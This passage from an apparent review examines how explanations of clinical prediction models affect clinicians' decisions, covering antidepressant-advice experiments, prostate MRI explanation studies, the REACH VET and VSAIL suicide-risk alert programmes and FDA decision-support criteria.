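Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, occurs when a clinician rejects a correct output and does worse on her own. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) treats both as risks, since people avoid a system they trust too little and misuse one they trust too much. Only two of the 40 studies it reviews concerned mental health.

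The antidepressant experiment shows signs of both over-reliance and under-reliance. The fall from 0.357 to 0.299 suggests over-reliance. Under-reliance lowered scores far more, because clinicians who saw the best drug at the top of the screen scored 0.384 out of a possible 1. Jacobs and colleagues say that all five drugs on the list were reasonable when the advice was right. If "reasonable" means a rating of at least 0.5, a clinician who picked from the list at random would have averaged at least 0.6.

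A rough calculation shows how few choices the advice needs to have changed. Suppose that each clinician either switched to the recommended drug or chose as she would have alone. The lower score with wrong advice would then mean that about 16% of choices switched to the bad drug:

$$\frac{0.357 - 0.299}{0.357} \approx 0.16$$

The higher score with right advice would mean that only about 4% switched to the good one:

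$$\frac{0.384 - 0.357}{1 - 0.357} \approx 0.04$$

The second figure may be too low. Clinicians may have accepted correct advice mostly when they would have chosen a good drug anyway, in which case following it would hardly have changed their scores.

Whether advice made a difference overall also depends on how often Jacobs and colleagues made it wrong. If clinicians reacted to advice the same way regardless of the share that was right, $q$, their average would be $0.299 + 0.085q$. This would equal their average without advice when about 68% of the advice was right, almost exactly the share in the experiment. Advice that was right 90% of the time would raise the average to about 0.376, and perfect advice only to 0.384. A more accurate model would have helped these clinicians very little unless they had also become more willing to follow it.

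An explanation could persuade clinicians to accept more of the right advice, help them notice wrong advice, or ideally do both. If it only made every recommendation more convincing, clinicians would score higher when the advice was right and lower when it was wrong, and whether patients benefited would depend on how often the model was wrong.

### Confident either way

Clinicians rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. The average was 3.67 without advice, 3.65 with correct advice and 3.62 with wrong advice. These differences were not significant. Clinicians who chose a worse drug because of the advice apparently felt about as sure as before. In a clinic, a doctor who felt that sure would have no particular reason to consult a colleague.

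The clinicians rated right advice as more useful than wrong advice, with averages of 3.52 and 3.40, a significant but very small difference. The kind of explanation had no significant effect on confidence or perceived usefulness. When the advice was wrong, the clinicians' decisions scored lowest with feature explanations, yet they rated the advice most useful in that condition, at 3.48 against 3.36 to 3.38 in the others. This gap in usefulness may be due to chance, but results like these are why preference ratings, such as those for CHiRPE's narratives, can't replace a measure of decisions.

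Surprisingly, clinicians who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy (a correlation of −0.19) and higher confidence (0.13), yet more familiar clinicians tended to rate the advice as more useful (0.32).

Perhaps these clinicians were sceptical of individual recommendations but liked the idea of such tools. Careless answering would produce much the same pattern. Someone who picked drugs at random from the 24 on the experts' list and gave high ratings for familiarity, confidence and the usefulness of the advice would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues do not raise this possibility.

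### How far the results apply

The way participants were recruited makes careless answers harder to rule out. The team found them through social media and word of mouth over two days in August 2019, and gave each a $20 gift card. The team excluded people who had prescribed antidepressants for less than a year, gave no specialty or were outside the United States, but the article doesn't mention any check of medical licences. Careless answers would add noise and lower every average, which could make real clinicians seem less accurate and less responsive to advice than they are.

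Reusing the patients may also have made the advice appear to matter less. The 17 scenarios used only five patient descriptions, so each clinician saw the same case three or four times. Because the order was random, a clinician could see good advice about a patient and remember it when the same patient came up later without advice. A clinician who recognised a case might also have repeated her earlier choice regardless of the recommendation.

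The standard is open to question. All the experts came from the northeastern United States, and agreement among three of the five was enough to settle a drug's rating. Clinicians without machine advice averaged 0.357, which is below the score for a fair choice. Ordinary prescribing may be that poor, or the experts' preferences may have been narrower than good practice requires. No patients took the drugs, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

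The clinicians also had only written descriptions, so they could not ask a patient whether a listed symptom, such as insomnia, was still present.

Finally, the team labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, to stop clinicians forming a view of how accurate the advice was. A psychiatrist who used one tool for a year would learn something about its mistakes, so the results are better evidence about her first week with it than about her later use.

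### Later experiments with advice about depression

In *Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist*, Maslej, Kloiber and colleagues (2023) had 83 psychiatrists and residents, mostly from one Canadian hospital, read notes from four visits by a fictional patient. After each note, participants rated a summary of it and a treatment recommendation. The researchers told half the participants that an AI had produced both, and the other half that the patient's own psychiatrist had.

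Participants were good at spotting bad recommendations, such as lowering the dose of a drug that was working. On a five-point scale, wrong recommendations averaged 1.80 and right ones 3.37. Participants were more forgiving of bad summaries, even though they had the full note to compare them with. Bad summaries averaged 2.95 and good ones 3.60. One of the bad summaries left out the patient's side effects and major sources of stress. A list of concepts taken from the notes is also a summary, so clinicians may be similarly forgiving when it leaves out something important.

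Participants also rated right recommendations higher when they believed a psychiatrist had made them (3.61 on average) than when they believed an AI had (3.13). The source made no significant difference to ratings of wrong recommendations. A bias against good AI advice could lead clinicians to rely on it too little, but Maslej and colleagues collected only ratings, not treatment decisions. They point out that the clinicians in the earlier experiment also rated wrong advice as less useful, but still chose worse drugs after seeing it. Every participant saw the same display, so the study can't compare explanations.

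The Canadian sample also casts some doubt on the sample in the antidepressant experiment. Only 6 of the 74 Canadian participants who answered chose one of the top two points on the scale for familiarity with AI. In the antidepressant experiment, four years before the Canadian results appeared, 96 of 220 clinicians described themselves as very or extremely familiar with machine learning.

Maslej and colleagues suggest, among other remedies, that clinicians decide before they see the advice, which has reduced over-reliance in other settings. *Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot that used this order with 13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care physicians. Each participant chose a drug for a fictional patient, used a prototype of the software, and then chose again. The data are from 2022, and the predictions were again simulated.

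The prototype displayed each drug's chance of bringing remission and its risks of weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. One version displayed only these probabilities. The others combined them into a score for each drug $j$ and ranked the drugs:

$$S_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, v_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $v_{ij}$ is the drug's value on outcome $i$, rescaled so that outcomes can be compared, and $w_i$ is the importance of that outcome. In one version, three senior psychiatrists set the weights; in the other, the clinician set them with sliders and watched the ranking change.

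Emma, one of the fictional patients, worries about sexual side effects. For her, sertraline has a 46% chance of remission and a 25% risk of sexual dysfunction, while bupropion has a 39% chance and a 5% risk. A simplified score, without the rescaling, is the weighted average of the chance of remission and the chance of avoiding sexual dysfunction. With equal weights, bupropion scores 67 and sertraline 60.5. If remission counts five times as much, sertraline scores 50.8 and bupropion 48.3. The order reverses when remission counts a little less than three times as much as avoiding the side effect. Emma can help decide how much weight each outcome should get.

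Bars showed how much each outcome contributed to a drug's score. Because the score is a weighted sum, the bars faithfully explain the ranking, but they don't explain the probabilities. A clinician could use the sliders to express what matters to Emma, but not to correct the model if it was wrong about her sleep, as a concept bottleneck would allow.

Participants rated the sliders most useful, at 4.18 out of 5, compared with 3.41 for the experts' weights and 3.27 for the probabilities alone. Kleinerman and colleagues also report that participants changed their choice of drug most often with the sliders, in six cases (33.3%), compared with five (26.3%) with the probabilities and three (15.8%) with the experts' weights. These counts are small because the study had few participants. The study also had no right answers, so nobody knows whether the new choices were better.

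Participants said 33 times that they had changed their choice, but the software recorded only 14 changes. It had no initial choice on record for 10 of the 66 cases, but even if all 10 had been changes, the total would have been 24. Clinicians' own reports can be badly wrong, so researchers who want to know whether an explanation affects decisions need to record the decisions.

### Trials with patients

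Two other trials measured how patients fared. *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues, 2025) randomised 47 clinicians in Canada and the United States. One group could use software that estimated a patient's chance of remission on each of ten treatments. The software also applied guidelines for managing depression at every visit. The control group received the results of patients' questionnaires and training in the same guidelines.

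After up to 12 weeks in the study, 12 of 42 patients in the software group and none of 19 in the control group were in remission. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.01), but Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the control patients, or roughly two people, to recover. If two had, the same test would have given a p-value of about 0.19. The test also treats patients as independent, although several could share a clinician. The trial stopped early for lack of money. Many of the researchers worked for the company that made the software or owned shares in it.

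Even if the benefit is real, the predictions may have contributed little to it. About two-thirds of clinicians opened the AI results at the first visit, when the software was meant to help them choose a drug, and hardly any did so later. Between 47% and 80% opened the guideline module at each visit. Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge that the trial cannot separate the effects of the software's different parts. The trial also did not compare explanations.

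The second trial is much larger. It tested PETRUSHKA, a tool that the University of Oxford (2026) describes as combining clinical and demographic information with patients' preferences, particularly about side effects. According to HCPLive, the tool produces a ranked list of antidepressants for the clinician and patient to discuss. The trial took place at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the United Kingdom. Its main outcome was whether patients had stopped their antidepressant for any reason within eight weeks (*Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics*, Psychiatric Times, 2026).

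In the PETRUSHKA group, 41 of 241 patients (17%) had stopped, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care. At 24 weeks, depression scores on the 27-point PHQ-9 were also about two points lower with the tool. This result is weaker because only 129 patients in each group supplied a score, and patients and clinicians could know who was using the tool.

The University of Oxford calls this trial the first demonstration that a clinical prediction tool for mental health is effective. The AID-ME researchers had claimed a benefit the year before, but the Oxford trial is far stronger evidence. However, it compared a complete tool with usual care, so it cannot isolate the effect of an explanation. Patients may have stayed on their drugs because the predictions were good, because someone had asked which side effects they most wanted to avoid, or because they had helped to choose the drug and so thought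 it worth continuing.

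## What explanations did for clinicians in other specialties

Psychiatry has few experiments that separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it comes with. Radiology has more, partly because researchers can show many doctors the same scan and often know the right answer from a biopsy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that interpret medical scans, tissue slides and photographs. These studies are therefore only indirect evidence about psychiatric predictions.

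Thirty-seven of the studies used attributions as explanations, often heatmaps that colour the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Eleven used examples, such as similar past cases, and only six used concepts.

### The concept-based studies

Bashir and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of the six studies, with 46 clinicians at six hospitals and a model that assesses ultrasound scans of fetal growth. The explanations referred to anatomical landmarks and image quality, and clinicians judged them useful in 75% of cases. Ud Din and colleagues rate the study as one of only eight with a low risk of bias. But these judgments of usefulness are clinicians' opinions, like the ratings of CHiRPE's narratives, and according to the review, the study measured neither trust nor diagnostic accuracy.

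The same is true of the only other study in the review that used a concept bottleneck model, which concerned melanoma. So even in imaging, there is very little evidence on whether clinicians make better decisions with concept bottleneck models, the only design that lets them correct a concept score.

The other concept-based studies are small. Five gastroenterologists in one study preferred concepts to heatmaps. About two-thirds of all the studies in the review had ten or fewer clinicians. The review's total of 861 clinicians seems to include 118 people who were not medical experts.

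### Heatmaps and named features on prostate scans

Prostate MRI allows the closest comparison between heatmaps and concepts. Radiologists score prostate lesions from 1 to 5 using PI-RADS, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes as a structured way of combining several kinds of MRI image. A score of 3 means the scan leaves doubt about whether the lesion is a significant cancer.

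Gulum, Trombley and colleagues (2024), in *Why Are Explainable AI Methods for Prostate Lesion Detection Rated Poorly by Radiologists?*, tested heatmaps with ten radiologists. In the first part of the study, each radiologist judged whether a lesion was present in 20 images with a heatmap (four for each of five methods) and five images without one. In the second part, the researchers tested four methods that also display how uncertain the explanation is.

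The article is less negative than the summary by Ud Din and colleagues, who report low trust, poor understanding and no clinical utility. The radiologists' average ratings of usefulness, on a five-point scale, ran from 2.0 for SHAP to 3.8 for BayLIME, and seven of the nine methods scored above 3. Some methods improved detection, raising F1 by up to 20%, while another made it worse. Gulum and colleagues list SHAP among the methods that helped, although the radiologists rated it the least useful.

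These differences between methods are very uncertain because ten radiologists judging four images each gives only 40 answers per method. If radiologists' true accuracy with a given method were 60%, chance alone could easily produce a measured accuracy anywhere from 45% to 75%.

The ratings are also hard to interpret because the radiologists had to rate how well a heatmap explained a classification they had not seen. The team had hidden the network's classification to avoid influencing them. The radiologists complained that the maps were noisy and often marked prostatitis, an inflammation of the prostate, instead of the lesion.

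The same team had already published results for the methods that display uncertainty. *Evaluating Uncertainty-Based Deep Learning Explanations for Prostate Lesion Detection* (Trombley, Gulum and colleagues, 2022) reports an F1 of 0.59 for radiologists alone, 0.64 with an explanation and 0.67 with an explanation and its uncertainty. The confidence intervals overlap, and the figure for radiologists alone comes from only 50 answers. Several ratings are identical in the two articles, so both articles probably describe the same experiment. Ud Din and colleagues also cite a companion study from 2022, again with ten radiologists, in which heatmaps did not improve detection. The evidence against heatmaps on prostate scans therefore depends heavily on one team's small pilots.

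The evidence for concept-based explanations comes from Hamm, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Explainable Deep Learning Model Informs Prostate Cancer Diagnosis at MRI*. They trained a network on scans of 1,224 men whose lesions had been biopsied. The network finds the main lesion, classifies it, and explains the classification in words and on the image, using features radiologists already rely on for PI-RADS scores. Experts confirmed that 80% of these explanations (1,080 of 1,352) were accurate.

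Seven readers then tried the system. On PI-RADS 3 lesions, it raised non-experts' confidence from 3.4 to 4.1 out of 5 and saved them 58 seconds. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that their accuracy rose by 18% and their sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, by 38%.

| | Heatmaps | PI-RADS features |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 10 radiologists | 7 readers, including non-experts |
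| Explanation | Coloured regions | Named features, in text and on the image |
| Network's classification | Hidden | Part of the assistance |
| Result | Mixed ratings; detection better with some methods and worse with others | Non-experts faster, more confident and more accurate on doubtful lesions |

Ud Din and colleagues take the contrast as support for their view that the type of explanation matters at least as much as having one. But the difference may have a simpler cause. As the table shows, Hamm and colleagues' readers also had a network locate and classify the lesion for them, which could have improved their accuracy without any explanation.

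Other prostate studies have found similar benefits from AI assistance in general. *Clinical readiness of artificial intelligence in urology and andrology* cites a study in which assistance raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.88 and cut reading time by 21%. In *AI-assisted vs unassisted identification of prostate cancer in magnetic resonance images*, assistance raised sensitivity from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, and non-experts again benefited most.

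Jin and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of a model's answer from the effect of its explanation in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded brain tumours on 25 scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's answer and 88.5% with the answer and a heatmap. The difference between the answer alone and the answer with a heatmap is about seven correct answers out of 875, which could be due to chance. When the heatmap led a surgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison with PI-RADS features, which radiologists use to assess prostate MRI scans.

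### Explanations of wrong answers

People often hope that an explanation will expose a bad prediction. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes an intensive care model that treated a priest's visit as a strong sign that the patient would soon die. A doctor who saw that reason would realise that the model might fail in a hospital where priests visit everyone.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested safety, for example by giving clinicians wrong outputs on purpose. Explanations helped in two, did harm in two, made no difference in one and had mixed effects in the other.

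Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment of this kind that Ud Din and colleagues describe. They had 92 radiologists make 2,760 decisions about mammograms with AI suggestions, some of them incorrect. The explanations were either heatmaps or heatmaps with numerical attributes, and neither made radiologists less likely to follow the incorrect suggestions. The experiment is not among the 51 because the researchers designed the explanations by hand, as the researchers in the antidepressant experiment did.

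Bergomi and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to judge whether patients needed to go into hospital. The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time, even though the researchers had deliberately included cases that it misclassified. They preferred SHAP to the other explanations in 58% of cases, but no type of explanation stopped them from following the model. The 86% does not show how much the explanations contributed, since clinicians may follow a prediction just as readily without an explanation.

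An experiment by Gallée and colleagues (2024) is closer to a test of concepts. Six clinicians saw scores for attributes of the image, along with typical examples, and became more confident both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Ud Din and colleagues discuss this result under attribution methods, although attribute scores are much like concept scores. Counting it with the concept-based studies would make their favourable view of concepts harder to defend, but six clinicians are too few for a firm conclusion.

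Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model. The clinicians were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest one, and they found the detailed versions harder to understand.

Cabitza and colleagues ran both experiments in which safety improved. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. They became more accurate, and their trust better matched the model's reliability. In the other, 16 readers saw similar past cases instead of an explanation of the model's answer, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both formats made clinicians compare alternatives, which CHiRPE's one-sided sentences and narratives do not.

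Psychiatric researchers could copy the design of an insulin-dosing study, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Doctors chose a dose alone, then saw the model's dose, then saw its explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the explanation, pairing features with other features' contributions. The recommended dose stayed the same, so any change in the doctors' decisions at the last step followed the false explanation.

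A study in psychiatry could show clinicians a predicted readmission risk of 62% and swap the contributions of insomnia and social support in the explanation. If clinicians found the swapped explanation as convincing as the real one, they would not be using the explanation to evaluate the prediction.

### More trust and better decisions

Reviews mostly find that explanations increase clinicians' trust. Ud Din and colleagues report that trust rose in 24 of the 33 imaging studies that measured it explicitly. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* covers seven imaging studies, of which four found more trust, two found little or no effect and one was unclear.

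Some of these studies only measured doctors' opinions. One surveyed 295 physicians at three Taiwanese hospitals. In another, 70% of pathologists agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed.

Clinicians can also trust an explanation that they have misunderstood. Ud Din and colleagues cite a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's outputs. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?* reports that participants tended to read red areas of prostate tissue as malignant, although red marked the areas that had most influenced the model. A psychiatrist could likewise think a long bar for insomnia means that the insomnia is severe.

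More trust improves decisions only if clinicians trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a clinician is right in 70% of cases on her own, a model is right in 60%, and she follows the model in 66% of cases. If she follows it equally often whether it is right or wrong, she will be right in about 63% of cases, which is worse than ignoring it. If she follows it in 90% of the cases it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, she still follows it in 66% overall, but she will be right in about 78%.

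A questionnaire about trust might give the same score to a clinician who follows the model only when it is right and one who also follows it when it is wrong. Researchers can tell the two apart only by recording clinicians' decisions separately for right and wrong outputs. An eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues (2024) gives some reason to doubt that explanations help clinicians catch errors. Physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe, which is when they most needed to examine it.

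### From scans to psychiatric records

Ud Din and colleagues limit their conclusions to images and point out that explanations may take other forms for text and health records. A more important difference is that when a model describes a dark area on a scan, the radiologist can look for it. Radiologists disagree too, and often do so over PI-RADS 3 lesions, according to Diagnostic Imaging. But Hamm and colleagues could settle whether a lesion was cancer by examining tissue.

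Psychiatrists judge how anxious a patient is from an interview and the record, and they may reasonably disagree because no tissue sample can settle the question. When three clinicians labelled sentences from psychosis records for Holderness and colleagues, they agreed only moderately, even about which subject a sentence concerned. *To explain or not to explain?* makes the general point that clinicians in some fields may have no agreed truth to compare an explanation against.

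If the software scores a patient's anxiety at 0.8 and her psychiatrist would have said 0.4, the software may have misread the notes, the patient may be hiding her distress, or the score may measure something different from what the psychiatrist means by anxiety. A psychiatrist who is unsure of her own estimate could easily defer to the score. The finding that explanations fail to protect clinicians from wrong advice therefore probably applies to psychiatry at least as strongly as to radiology. The benefits that Hamm and colleagues found are less likely to carry over, because their readers could compare each named feature with the image.

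A tumour is either present or absent on the day of the scan, so a researcher can plant a wrong answer and count how many clinicians notice. But readmission has not happened yet when the psychiatrist reads the prediction. If the model gives a patient a 62% risk of readmission and she stays well, the model may still have been right, since 38 of every 100 such patients should stay well. An experiment in psychiatry would do better to plant errors in the concepts, such as insomnia recorded as the patient's when it was her mother's, and count how many clinicians find them.

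Psychiatrists have one advantage in that they can question the patient, whereas radiologists usually have to work from the image. Questioning works best for concrete facts such as hours of sleep, a previous admission or where the patient is living, which a relative or another record can often confirm. A psychiatrist can check these concepts in much the same way as a radiologist checks a lesion, but she has to rely much more on her own judgement when checking anxiety or hopelessness.

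## Suicide-risk alerts and what a reviewer must be able to check

Two American health systems already use models of suicide risk to choose which patients clinicians should contact or question. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs REACH VET, which produces a monthly list of high-risk patients. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee developed VSAIL, which can trigger an alert when a patient arrives for an appointment. Both models use coded fields in the medical record, so neither tests concept-based explanations, but clinicians would have to use such explanations in settings like these.

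### A monthly list of veterans

The VA introduced REACH VET nationally in 2017. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that scores everyone who has used VA care in the past two years and selects the highest-scoring 0.1% at each of 141 facilities. In 2021 it flagged about 6,800 patients a month, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*. The original model was a regression formula with 61 inputs, including diagnoses, medication, use of services and earlier suicide attempts.

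A coordinator at each facility opens a dashboard, works out which clinician should act and notifies that person. The clinician then reviews the patient's care, contacts the patient and records what happened. The clinician and patient may write a safety plan together or arrange closer monitoring. Eagan's *National implementation of a suicide prevention outreach program* describes a dashboard that provided names and tracked what staff had done. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* outlines the process without mentioning reasons for a patient's score, so it is unclear whether clinicians see any.

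Measuring the programme's effect is difficult because patients often enter the top tier around a crisis, and many then improve anyway. McCarthy and colleagues therefore compared them with patients just below the threshold, both during the programme and before it existed. The table gives the change in the share of patients with a documented suicide attempt, from the six months before they entered a tier to the six months after:

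| Change in percentage points | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |

Attempts in the top tier fell by 7 points without the programme and by 2 points more with it. After adjusting for age and sex, the team reports an extra fall of 5 points. It is odd that adjusting for two characteristics more than doubled the estimate, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Patients also completed slightly more appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan.

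The programme had no detectable effect on deaths. In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed patients for up to two years and estimated a hazard ratio for suicide of 0.92, where 1 means no effect. The confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the result is compatible with anything from a 32% lower suicide rate to a 24% higher one. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year.

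The VA replaced the model in June 2025, after most of this evidence had been gathered. Version 2.0 adds military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and drops race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). An explanation of the original model's scores could not have listed military sexual trauma as a reason, however relevant it was to the patient. The new version is also harder to explain. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes it as combining several models and using 650 predictors. A reviewer could not realistically check 650 attributions for one veteran, so it would make sense to group them under a few clinical concepts, as long as the groups reflected what the model used.

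### A pop-up in the neurology clinic

VSAIL estimates the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. Its inputs are demographic data, diagnoses, medication, past use of care and neighbourhood deprivation (Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues, 2022, *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*). It doesn't use clinicians' notes, so it can take account of insomnia only if someone has coded it or prescribed a drug for it. Leaving out the notes seems to make its predictions worse. In *Applying Network Analysis and Supervised Learning to Electronic Clinical Notes*, combining coded data with notes raised average precision, a measure of how often a model's alarms are right, from 0.19 to 0.41.

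*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of presenting the alert in Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, which did not routinely screen for suicide risk. VSAIL gave a risk of at least 2% at 596 of 7,732 appointments. At about half of these, chosen at random, a window interrupted the clinician. At the others, a panel beside the record displayed "elevated suicide risk score", and the clinician could hover over it to open the same window. From there, the clinician could assess the patient with a standard questionnaire or another way.

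| | Interruptive alert | Passive alert |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Assessment documented in the notes | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

For the first difference, Walsh and colleagues report an 18-fold ratio of odds. Clinicians decided to assess risk about 11 times as often with the interruptive alert as with the passive one. Only about half of those decisions led to a documented assessment, though some clinicians may have assessed risk without recording it. In the same clinics a year earlier, clinicians had documented assessments for 8% of comparable appointments, so there was no sign that the passive alert helped.

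The team describes the alerts in some detail but mentions no list of reasons for a patient's score. Both groups could open the same window, so the trial can't show whether showing reasons would have made a difference. It does show that a good explanation wouldn't help in a panel that clinicians ignore. A follow-up trial could interrupt every clinician and add the main concepts behind the score to half of the windows, then compare how many patients the clinicians assessed and what they found.

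Nobody in either group had a recorded suicide attempt or episode of suicidal thoughts in the next 30 days. The trial was too small to test whether alerts prevent attempts. The average predicted risk was 3.4% in one group and 3.3% in the other, so if the scores were accurate probabilities, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide. Some may have done so and gone to another hospital. Early screening can't explain the difference, because clinicians screened hardly anyone in the passive group. More likely, the scores were much too high as probabilities for these patients, even if they ranked patients well. An explanation that divided 3.4% between depression and insomnia could then be faithful to the model and still lead the clinician to overestimate the danger.

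### Most flagged patients will not attempt suicide

Even a well-calibrated model flags mostly people who will not attempt suicide, because attempts are rare. Imagine 100,000 appointments, 300 of them followed by an attempt within 30 days. A model flags 3,000 appointments, including 120 of the 300:

| | Attempt | No attempt | Share followed by an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All appointments | 300 | 99,700 | 0.3% |
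| Flagged | 120 | 2,880 | 4% |
| Flagged, and the clinician finds the reasons convincing | 108 | 2,592 | 4% |
| Flagged, and the reasons hold up when the clinician asks the patient | 114 | 2,016 | 5% |

The model is useful because flagged patients have 13 times the average risk. Still, 96 of every 100 flagged appointments are not followed by a suicide attempt.

Now suppose the screen lists an earlier attempt, depression and insomnia as reasons. The clinician finds such lists convincing for 90% of the flagged patients who will attempt suicide. But she also finds them convincing for 90% of those who won't, because the same concepts put both groups above the threshold. The risk among patients with a convincing list is still 4%. In general,

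$$\text{odds after reading} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{share of attempters with a convincing list}}{\text{share of others with a convincing list}}$$

and here the fraction is 0.9/0.9, or 1. The list can easily make the danger feel greater, since three familiar reasons are more vivid than a percentage, but the model has already counted them.

Checking the reasons can help. In the last row of the table, the clinician asks each patient about the listed concepts and finds a serious mistake, such as a relative's insomnia attributed to the patient, for 5% of those who will attempt suicide and 30% of the others. If she sets those patients' alerts aside, she misses 6 of the 120 who will attempt suicide, and the risk among the remaining patients rises only to about 5%.

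Psychiatric Times' *Should Accrediting Bodies Require AI for Suicide Risk Stratification in Emergency Settings?* gives a hypothetical case: if 1% of patients have the outcome and a model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, 8.3% of its alarms are right. Real figures can be much lower. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction model* reports that 0.05% of the patients the model flagged, or one in 2,000, died by suicide. Over a longer period, six months, McCarthy and colleagues found 0.28%, or about one in 360. The model did better when the outcome included attempts, which are much more common than deaths, but its accuracy was still low.

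Whether a 4% risk justifies acting depends on the action. In the invented clinic, clinicians would ask 25 flagged patients a few questions for each one who would go on to attempt suicide, which seems well worth doing. Detaining 25 people in hospital for the same purpose would be indefensible. The alert should therefore show how many similar patients attempt suicide, next to any list of reasons.

A list of reasons also doesn't help patients the model misses. REACH VET's model failed to flag 98.1% of those who died by suicide, largely because it flags only the 0.1% of patients with the highest predicted risk. That group accounted for 1.9% of the deaths, about 19 times its share of patients. But clinicians get no alert for the other patients, so they have no explanation to dispute.

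### When clinicians want reasons

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses who work in Australian intensive care, so the study is only indirect evidence about psychiatry. Its example was a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate and shows the three factors that contributed most to the alert.

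Participants wanted explanations mainly for complicated patients and difficult decisions, and saw less need for them in routine matters such as allocating beds. They thought junior staff would benefit more than senior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. Seven participants asked for explanations to be short and optional, and six wanted to know how certain the prediction was.

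Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate rather than length of stay. Similarly, in a psychiatric model, an earlier suicide attempt may be the strongest predictor, but the clinician usually knows about it and can't change it. Poor sleep this week may contribute less to the score but be more useful to display.

For 12 participants, trust depended on whether the tool agreed with their own thinking, and seven wanted explanations that fitted how they already understood the patient. This preference for plausibility is understandable, but an unexpected explanation might be more valuable. If a psychiatrist already believes a patient's main problem is anxiety, an explanation that names alcohol gives her something new to ask about. Four participants said that a plausible explanation could challenge their view as well as reinforce it.

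The researchers also showed participants two explanations of the same alert, produced by different methods. Participants were not much troubled when the explanations disagreed, as long as the prediction was right, because they would examine the patient anyway. One senior doctor trusted the tool to "give me a list of people that I should see" but not to choose drugs. That attitude suits a programme like REACH VET. However, all the alerts in the interviews were correct, so the study can't show whether the same clinicians would notice a bad explanation of a wrong alert.

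### What the FDA expects a clinician to be able to review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. Its current guidance is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), and the consultancy Innolitics reproduces the version of 29 January in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026). Under American law, software for health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions:

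1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from medical tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

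Software that fails a condition is still legal, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Some models fall under these rules however clear their explanations are. ConceptNeuro, for example, fails the first condition because it uses brain scans.

A risk score can fail the third condition if it amounts to a specific output or directive instead of a set of options. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It will enforce them if the decision is urgent, because it considers a clinician unlikely to have time to review the basis. Before 2026 the FDA treated urgency as part of the third condition, and it now treats it as part of the fourth. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, present these examples:

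| Software predicts or detects | FDA's approach |
|---|---|
| Future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| The same events within the next 24 hours | Regulates as a device |
| Death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Does not intend to enforce device rules |
| Hospital admission for heart failure, from data such as daily heart rate | Regulates as a device |
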